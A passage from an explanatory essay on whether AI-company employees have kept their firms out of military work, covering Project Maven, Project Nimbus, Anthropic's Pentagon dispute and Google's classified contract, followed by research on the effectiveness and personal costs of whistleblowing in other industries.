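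Union organising elsewhere in the industry has either fallen short of recognition or helped contract workers rather than the companies' own employees. Google agreed in autumn 2026 to let the union Prospect meet about 7,000 of its British staff, as a new employment law required, but the agreement excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has negotiated agreements for Google's contractors although Google's parent company does not recognise it, according to a story carried by traeai. About 14,000 security guards who protect the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies authorised a strike in September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for staffing agencies and have no part in decisions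 about AI models.

Even if DeepMind's staff win their ballot, Google may not have to bargain over what they care about most. British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers similarly argue that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over contracts and technologies. If so, the organisers would have to win concessions on contracts and technologies through publicity or the threat of a strike. An individual right to refuse a project is probably their most attainable ethical demand, because it concerns the work an employee can be told to do and leaves Google free to choose its customers.

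## Have AI staff kept their companies out of military work?

In 2018 Google staff persuaded the company to give up a contract with the US Defense Department. In 2026 they opposed a much broader contract, but Google signed it anyway. By then the company had dropped its public promise not to build weapons, and staff at Microsoft and OpenAI had been in similar disputes with their employers.

### Project Maven

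The Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage and flag them for a person to check. Google joined in September and helped the department train image-recognition models. According to internal emails that later reached the press, Google's share was about $15 million over 18 months. This was a trivial sum for the company, but its sales staff hoped the project would lead to far larger contracts.

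Most employees knew nothing about the work until early 2018, when colleagues who had come across it began discussing it on Google's internal message boards. The news site Gizmodo made it public on 6 March. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, staff then questioned the project at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, defended it.

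Staff also wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). The signers expected the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, and wrote that this did not make the project any less risky for Google, which reached directly into the lives of billions of users (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). The letter had about 3,100 signatures when newspapers reported it in early April and more than 4,000, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce, by the middle of May.

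According to The Week's *Project Maven*, Google defended its work by saying that the software was open source, was available to any cloud customer and only flagged images for human review, with the aim of saving lives. A company spokesman said most people had signed before Google could explain the project. The description of the software may well have been accurate, but it did not answer the objection. The person reviewing the images might be looking for targets, and better flagging would make them easier to find even if the software never fired a weapon.

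About a dozen Google employees resigned over the company's military work, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*. Earlier that year, nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which isolates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed one to bid for more sensitive military work. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. The refusal only delayed the air gap, which Google later built.

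On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following March. People at the meeting told Gizmodo she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her remark is unusually good evidence that the protest changed the decision, because she was the executive responsible and the outcome matched the staff's first demand. Academics and journalists added to the pressure, but they were largely following the staff.

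Google met much of the second demand a week later by publishing a set of AI principles. These ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help injure them, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. They allowed other military work, such as training and cybersecurity, so they fell short of what the staff had asked for. They still had some effect in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would comply with them. Google also said that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

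### Maven without Google

The Defense Department soon replaced Google on Maven. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Several firms took over parts of the work, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main one. In 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the department raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. An American official said in February 2024 that the military had used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Google staff who protested were right about where the project was heading. Their protest kept Google out of the project but didn't stop it, which is roughly what one would expect from the argument from replaceability.

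Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and another executive wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security. Under the new principles, Google considers whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks.

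This change gives Google more freedom to judge individual projects, which has some merit, since a ban on weapons would rule out much of what Ukraine needs to shoot down drones. But staff could check a contract against the old list of forbidden uses, whereas management can nearly always argue that a project's benefits outweigh its risks.

The Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. People Matters' *Around 600 Google employees ask CEO Sundar Pichai to stop AI work* reports that by March 2026 the company was also promising to supply AI agents for unclassified military use. The 2018 protest therefore kept Google from taking most large military contracts for about four years, and from openly accepting weapons work for nearly seven.

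### Google, Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said that the contract isn't aimed at sensitive or classified military work, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) says the contract provides Israel's military and main weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Staff at both companies began objecting in 2021, and their campaign grew after the war in Gaza started in October 2023.

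On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine that evening. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all according to the organisers. It said the protesters had taken over workspaces, damaged property and stopped colleagues from working, and that it had confirmed the involvement of everyone it dismissed. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only stood nearby. The contract continued, and Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

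Google tolerated a petition in 2018 but dismissed employees over a sit-in in 2024. The dismissals don't by themselves show that Google had become less tolerant of dissent, because almost any employer would treat occupying an office more severely than signing a petition. However, dismissing people who may have been bystanders would have made other employees more cautious about joining any protest.

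Microsoft's dispute with staff over its sales to the Israeli military ended differently. Staff had been protesting for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of them for disrupting events. In May 2025 it announced that a review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft products to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, had stored a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe.

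Microsoft ordered a second review nine days later. It then dismissed four more protesters, two of whom had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft said the group had broken its policies and created safety concerns. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had supported parts of the report and that the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

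The reporting influenced the decision more than the protests did. A report with specific evidence led to a partial withdrawal in seven weeks, after more than a year of protest had led only to a review that changed nothing. Smith thanked the Guardian, explaining that its sources had information that Microsoft could not have obtained from its customer's private files. The withdrawal also matched the report much more closely than it matched the staff's demand that Microsoft end every contract with the Israeli military, since most of those contracts continued.

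But the reporting relied partly on staff. The journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside both the company and Israeli intelligence, so some insiders probably did more by supplying evidence than their colleagues did by demonstrating. The demonstrations may also have made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore. The effect on Palestinians is doubtful, because the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's.

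### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already doing military work when its dispute with the Pentagon began, with its model Claude running on classified systems. According to the company's court filing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

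Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person in control. On surveillance, he said the law had not caught up with AI. An American agency can legally buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers, and a model can combine these into a detailed picture of someone's life. The department replied that it did not intend to break the law, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

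In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. The company refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 4 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, which let his department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Amodei himself decided to refuse, so his decision is poor evidence that staff can force a company to do so. The staff pressure was at rival companies, where hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to keep the same two limits. If all the leading companies had refused, the government could not have played them off against each other.

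OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the night of the deadline. Sam Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits, and he claimed that the agreement protected them. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deal led to dissent among OpenAI's staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in early March, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

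The renegotiation was the clearest concession by any AI company to critics of military work in 2026. OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Staff deserve only part of the credit, because customers were cancelling their subscriptions at the same time.

### Google's classified contract

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent a similar deal at his own company. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives a detailed but openly partisan account. Turner thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned but would struggle to do without Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who helped lead work on the Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition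 asking Dean to oppose the deal.

In March 2026 Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. A New York Times report that Turner quotes suggests that the brief added to Pentagon officials' fear that Google might withdraw from military work again. They were already reluctant to depend on Google because it had abandoned Maven after the staff protest of 2018.

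Turner also used his holiday to write 25 pages of possible contract terms. They would have allowed uses such as missile defence but forbidden autonomous targeting without human control. A review body would have privately advised the chief scientist and Pichai, and an annual report to Google's AI staff would have disclosed each time they overruled it. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy employees. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

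Google signed in late April, just after more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* quotes their warning that unless he did, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge". The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000. That was about half a per cent of staff at Google's parent company, whose workforce had more than doubled since 2018, and a tenth of the share that had signed the letter against Maven.

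The contract lets the department use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". It states that the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who spoke to Nolan said this wording does not bind the government. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's terms were stricter, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

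Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, gave two reasons for the staff's weaker position. Layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs, and after 2018 Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that organisers had used. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter.

Google also had more to lose by giving in to its staff in 2026 than it had over Maven. Abandoning Maven cost it about $15 million in existing business. In 2026 management could reasonably fear that the government would treat Google as it had treated Anthropic, and Google sells far more to the government than Anthropic did. Management could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military.

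Several people resigned over the contract. Turner left, and *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several others had left or were about to. Google has not announced any change to the contract.

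Dean also left, in August, but the evidence is too weak to count him among the protesters. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge but concedes that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gives more ordinary explanations for the upheaval at DeepMind that month.

Google still turns down some military work. Turner notes that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, and he takes this as a sign that the review can change the company's decisions. But reviewers need to know what the customer plans to do, and a contract for any lawful purpose does not require the Pentagon to tell them.

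### When the customer is a state

A government that meets resistance from one company can usually buy from another. The Defense Department reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of Anthropic's refusal. On 1 May it named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Few other customers can attract so many large competitors at once.

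Secrecy is a greater obstacle to staff. The people who objected to Maven knew roughly what the software did, because they or their colleagues had worked on it. An engineer who improves Gemini today cannot find out whether an analyst used it last week to summarise maintenance records or to select targets. The company's managers may not know either. Staff can't protest against a harmful use they don't know about. Leaking classified information can also send a person to prison, whereas leaking a company's plans usually leads to dismissal or a lawsuit.

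Governments also write contracts with employee protests in mind. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that the Nimbus agreement forbids Google and Amazon from cutting off Israel's access, even if its use breaks their normal terms of service. Israeli officials had reportedly feared that the companies would give in to their employees or shareholders. If the report is right, Google's staff were demanding something in 2024 that the company had already agreed not to do, and Microsoft was able to withdraw services partly because it had made no such promise.

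The government can also punish the company. It designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down and permanently blocked the one made under a law aimed at adversaries who might compromise military systems. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not use that dispute to cut the supplier off from unrelated business.

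The other law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under this law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude would block a military task.

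Both rulings remain in effect. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ban does not extend to the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by the end of November.

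Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has tested that figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* also reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, a record for any company. A very large company with mostly private customers can evidently survive this punishment. A company that depended on government contracts might not, and its staff would have to ask their managers to risk everyone's jobs.

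### Should engineers overrule an elected government?

The democratic objection to these protests is that voters elect the people who control the armed forces but not the staff of Google. Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance or weapon, and courts can stop officials who break the law. If a few hundred engineers decide which lawful operations the military can carry out, they take that decision away from the public, who can't vote them out. Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, made this argument during the Anthropic dispute when he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair.

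The objection applies whatever the engineers' politics. Staff who can stop their company from helping with surveillance could also stop it from helping Ukraine defend itself. The Chinese and Russian governments are also unlikely to let their engineers refuse military work, so staff vetoes in democracies could leave democratic armies with worse tools than their opponents have.

The usual reply is that declining to help a government is different from overruling it. The Pentagon could still run Maven, and did so with other suppliers. In peacetime, a free country generally lets people choose their work and companies choose their customers, and Judge Lin's ruling protects that choice. The staff at Google and OpenAI signed letters and resigned, whereas an engineer who secretly altered a model to fail during an operation would be overruling elected officials in a much stronger sense.

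This reply is convincing as long as the government has other suppliers. It would be weaker if only three or four companies had models good enough for some vital defensive task and their staff all refused to work on it. The government would then have to go without, build its own model or force a company to supply one. The engineers would have something close to a veto over defence policy, with no mandate for it. The United States is far from that position, with eight companies signed up, but the objection would be stronger if staff protest became much more effective.

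Defenders of the protests also question how democratic the decision was. Congress has never voted on whether the military may use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data. The practice is lawful largely because the relevant laws are older than the technology. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore lets department officials decide, often in secret. Staff who insist on a public limit may give voters their first chance to consider the question. But this argument mainly justifies publicity and lobbying for a new law. It doesn't show that the company's own limit should be final, and Turner himself says that Google should have pressed Congress for legal safeguards.

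The appeals court's majority had a narrower, practical worry that critics of the government should take seriously. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what he asks. If a company refuses a contract openly and in advance, he has time to find another supplier, but a restriction he discovers during the operation could get people killed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not let the government blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Both sides could accept that objectors should state their limits before the military relies on their work.

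The objection also assumes that the engineers and the voters are citizens of the same country. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supported the Maven protest, asked why a global company with access to billions of people's lives should strengthen one country's military. An American engineer at Google can at least vote for or against the government that uses her work, but Liguori, an Italian who was living in London, had no vote in the election that put Hegseth in charge of the Pentagon.

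## Does whistleblowing work in other industries, and what does it cost?

Google's staff did not know how the Pentagon would use Gemini, so they could not tell the public. The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had much better evidence. They knew which part might fail and in what weather, and they told the people who could stop the launch, but it went ahead and all seven people on board died.

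### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer in Utah at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was built in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint meant to keep the burning gas inside. Michigan Public (2026) recounts that hot gas got past an inner ring on the second shuttle flight. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters and found blackened grease between the rings. He suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to seal the joint quickly.

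That July he warned his managers in a memo that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force on the problem, but according to GlobalSpec, he later said it lacked resources and management support.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that it should wait until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster manager replied that the data were inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. His objection was fair on the evidence he had, since both sides were comparing only the flights that had shown damage. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later looked at every flight and found damage on 3 of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. The engineers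 were right and had the data to show it, but nobody had compared damage with temperature across all the flights before the call.

A senior NASA official said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it, so Thiokol had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) reports that five engineers argued against it. Boisjoly remembered less support in *Post-Disaster Treatment*. He wrote that he and Arnie Thompson carried on the argument, two others spoke a few sentences, and everyone else kept quiet.

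Up to this point Boisjoly had only raised objections through normal channels. He became a whistleblower after the disaster. The company's lawyers advised its witnesses to answer the commission's questions with yes or no and volunteer nothing, but he gave his memos to a commission member. He also contradicted his general manager's testimony that the engineers had been divided about the launch.

His warnings did not delay the launch, and investigators would probably have traced the disaster to the joint without him, from photographs and wreckage. But his testimony and documents showed the public that Thiokol had known about the danger and that its managers had overruled the people who understood it best. This strengthened the case for a thorough redesign. NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months, while engineers redesigned the joint.

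According to Boisjoly, Thiokol kept him away from NASA and the main redesign from mid-March, while telling him how important he was to it. On 1 May 1986 the head of the company's aerospace business rebuked him for airing dirty laundry. The next day he and a colleague, Allan McDonald, described their new duties to the commission, whose chairman was visibly upset. After criticism from Congress, Thiokol formally restored both men to their positions, but some colleagues thought their testimony was harming the company. Boisjoly stopped work that July and went on sick leave. He then received disability pay, set at 60 per cent of his salary and due to end after two years. *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*, in Physics Today, quotes an obituary that mentions his headaches, double vision and depression.

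Most of this is Boisjoly's own account. McDonald's experience was different. He had refused to sign the launch approval and also testified, but he worked on the new joint and stayed at Thiokol until he retired in 2001.

Boisjoly also sued Thiokol under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. A federal judge dismissed the case in 1988, partly because he considered the company's certification of the boosters as fit to fly an engineering judgement, which could not be true or false in the way the law required.

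### When is an employee obliged to speak?

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known account of when an employee may go public about a danger and when she must. Writing in the early 1980s about engineers and unsafe products, he set out five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
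3. The superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk she takes.

Whistleblowing is permissible if the first three conditions hold and required if all five do. De George was trying to be fair to both the company and the employee. A public accusation can badly damage a company, so it should first have a chance to put things right. An employee, in turn, is not obliged to wreck her career if speaking out will change nothing.

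On the night before the launch, Boisjoly met the second condition but had no time to approach Thiokol's board. He probably failed the fourth as well, since he had just shown NASA's engineers his evidence without convincing them. De George's account therefore would not have required him to call a newspaper. That seems a reasonable limit on what to demand of a tired engineer at midnight, but it also means that the duty to go public weakens as the danger becomes harder to prove.

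In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), another philosopher, Michael Davis, argued that De George had misunderstood the source of the duty to blow the whistle. De George treated the whistleblower as a rescuer who prevents harm to strangers. Davis objected that people do not normally have a duty to rescue others when doing so would badly harm themselves, as whistleblowing often does. Some whistleblowers also reveal wrongs that have injured nobody, and whistleblowers usually fail to prevent the harm. Boisjoly, for example, testified after the crew had died.

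Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his account, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes, justifiably and correctly, that it is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Boisjoly's case fits this well. Thiokol was giving investigators a misleading account of a decision about the joints he worked on, partly using technical details he had supplied, so his silence would have helped it mislead them.

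Davis's conditions for a duty to blow the whistle do not include success. Like the reason for refusing a job that someone else will take, the duty depends on what a person takes part in, not on what she can prevent. Oddly, an accountant who finds a concealed test result in a shared folder, but has done nothing to further the project, has no duty under Davis's account even if nobody else will ever report it. Davis also requires that the whistleblower's belief be true, which is awkward for an AI researcher who thinks a training run is recklessly dangerous, because she may not learn for years whether she had a duty to say so.

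The two accounts can be combined. Complicity explains why the engineer who built the system owes the public more than a bystander does, and De George's conditions help her decide whether speaking is worth the personal consequences. His fifth condition is partly factual, and economists and accounting researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about it, mostly from the United States.

### Whether reports change anything

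Employees are an important source of information about fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Someone other than the company's management did so in 152 cases. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13 per cent, auditors about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, 7 per cent.

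The researchers credited only whoever first exposed each scandal. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower. They also could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and regulators, so the 17 per cent figure is probably too low.

Every fraud in this sample became public, so the sample cannot show how often a report succeeds. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, came closer by following companies after an employee had made an allegation. These companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years after the year of the allegation. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* adds that they had been more likely than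 others to misreport before the allegations, which suggests that many of the complaints had substance. It also means that some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since companies tend to improve after an unusually bad period.

Wilde's explanation, quoted in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that the SEC or another agency may look at them more closely. If so, the employee's report works because a regulator could act on it. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Wilde and colleagues, 2017) also found higher penalties in cases that involved a whistleblower, though this may be partly because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst frauds.

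Complaints that never leave the company seem to help too. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million reports, mostly from employees, made through the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 American companies. More than half concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8.1 per cent workplace safety and only 0.7 per cent accounting. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. An earlier version of the study, which the two researchers summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), found that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

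This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. But it counts against the assumption that many complaints are a sign of a bad company. Stubben and Welch also explain why managers may dislike hotlines. Anonymous reports can replace frank conversations, employees who expect to be fired can file weak complaints to gain legal protection, and the records can become evidence in court.

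Most of these studies measure money, but a preliminary paper by Heese and Leonelli (2025), *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, looks at physical safety. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, issues a press release about a violation if the fine exceeds a threshold. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where a violation had led to a press release with counties in the same state where the fine had been too low for one. After a press release, nearby employees in the same industry sent about 15 per cent more tips. Inspections rose by about 14 per cent, and violations and penalties by 21 per cent.

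Injury rates also fell over the following two years. The paper reports a total of 191 fewer injuries, but the figures it gives for the calculation multiply out to about two. The publicity might also have frightened employers into improving safety without any tip. The evidence that tips lead inspectors to violations is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent injuries.

Leaks can have an effect before a regulator acts. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) reports that after the first leak of customer data from a tax-haven bank, depositors suddenly withdrew money from tax havens. Banks known to help tax evaders lost market value, unlike banks with no known ties to evasion. Depositors and investors could react immediately because they learned from the leak exactly what risks they faced.

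### What it costs the person who reports

The most quoted figure on retaliation comes from Dyck and colleagues. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had dismissed them, pressured them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. That figure is based on only 17 people. Another ten employees in the sample had hidden their identities, presumably because they expected similar treatment.

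*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) confirms that retaliation is common, using a much larger sample drawn from more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Employees said the company had dismissed them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16 per cent and demoted them in about 6 per cent. Only 21 per cent of cases involved no retaliation. These figures come from the employees' own court papers, and an employer may give a different reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

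The long-term damage looks smaller in this study than in the famous cases. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3 to 8.6 per cent) lower, and the gap remained ten years later. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found work within about a year, and 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as their old one.

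Some of these findings may be too optimistic. The income estimates are based on the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so they would miss a loss of income that did not make someone move house. People whose careers have collapsed may also be less likely to keep a networking profile.

Bankhead (2010) summarises research on a smaller group that had a harder time: 26 people who had helped the government recover money from drug companies. Six divorced or had severe marital problems during the investigations, and 13 reported stress-related illnesses. Their median share of the money recovered was $3 million, yet most felt that the money had not been worth what they went through. Even so, 22 of the 26 thought that what they had done was important. The research had no comparison group, and lawsuits against large drug companies are unusually long and bitter. But most of what these people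 described would not appear in a database of divorces and court records.

Nobody has found a personality type that reliably predicts who will report wrongdoing or who will face retaliation for it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predicted whether people said they would report better than they predicted whether people did. Retaliation depended mainly on the circumstances, such as how much support the person had from managers. A survey in which most AI researchers said they would report a dangerous model would therefore be weak evidence that they would do so.

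### Rewards and the cost of losing a job

Money makes employees more willing to report. Successful claimants under the False Claims Act receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such cases are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare but only 14 per cent elsewhere. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies.

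Dey and colleagues tested whether rewards attract false accusations and encourage employees to go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem, as critics worry. They used appeals court rulings that made rewards more generous in some parts of the United States than in others. Courts in the areas with more generous rewards received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The government investigated the average allegation for 36.5 per cent longer, and a slightly larger share ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not mostly worthless. The share of employees who had first complained inside the company did not fall.

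The average whistleblower in the study could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover two decades of the estimated income loss. Actual payments vary widely. Dyck and colleagues give an average of $46.7 million for successful claimants, but that figure comes from three settled cases, which took five to ten years.

Reducing the financial harm of dismissal also increases reporting. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less harmful without changing anything else about reporting. Employees then made more safety complaints, and inspectors found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely. An abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers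 from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9 per cent.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had led more employees to expose fraud, though their data ended only two years later. Employees may have been right to doubt the protections. In a review of 677 retaliation complaints, cited by Heese and Leonelli, only 2 per cent ended in a ruling for the employee. Heese and Leonelli themselves found that press releases led to more tips mainly in states with strong unions, where people had less reason to fear their employer.

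### From fraud to forecasts

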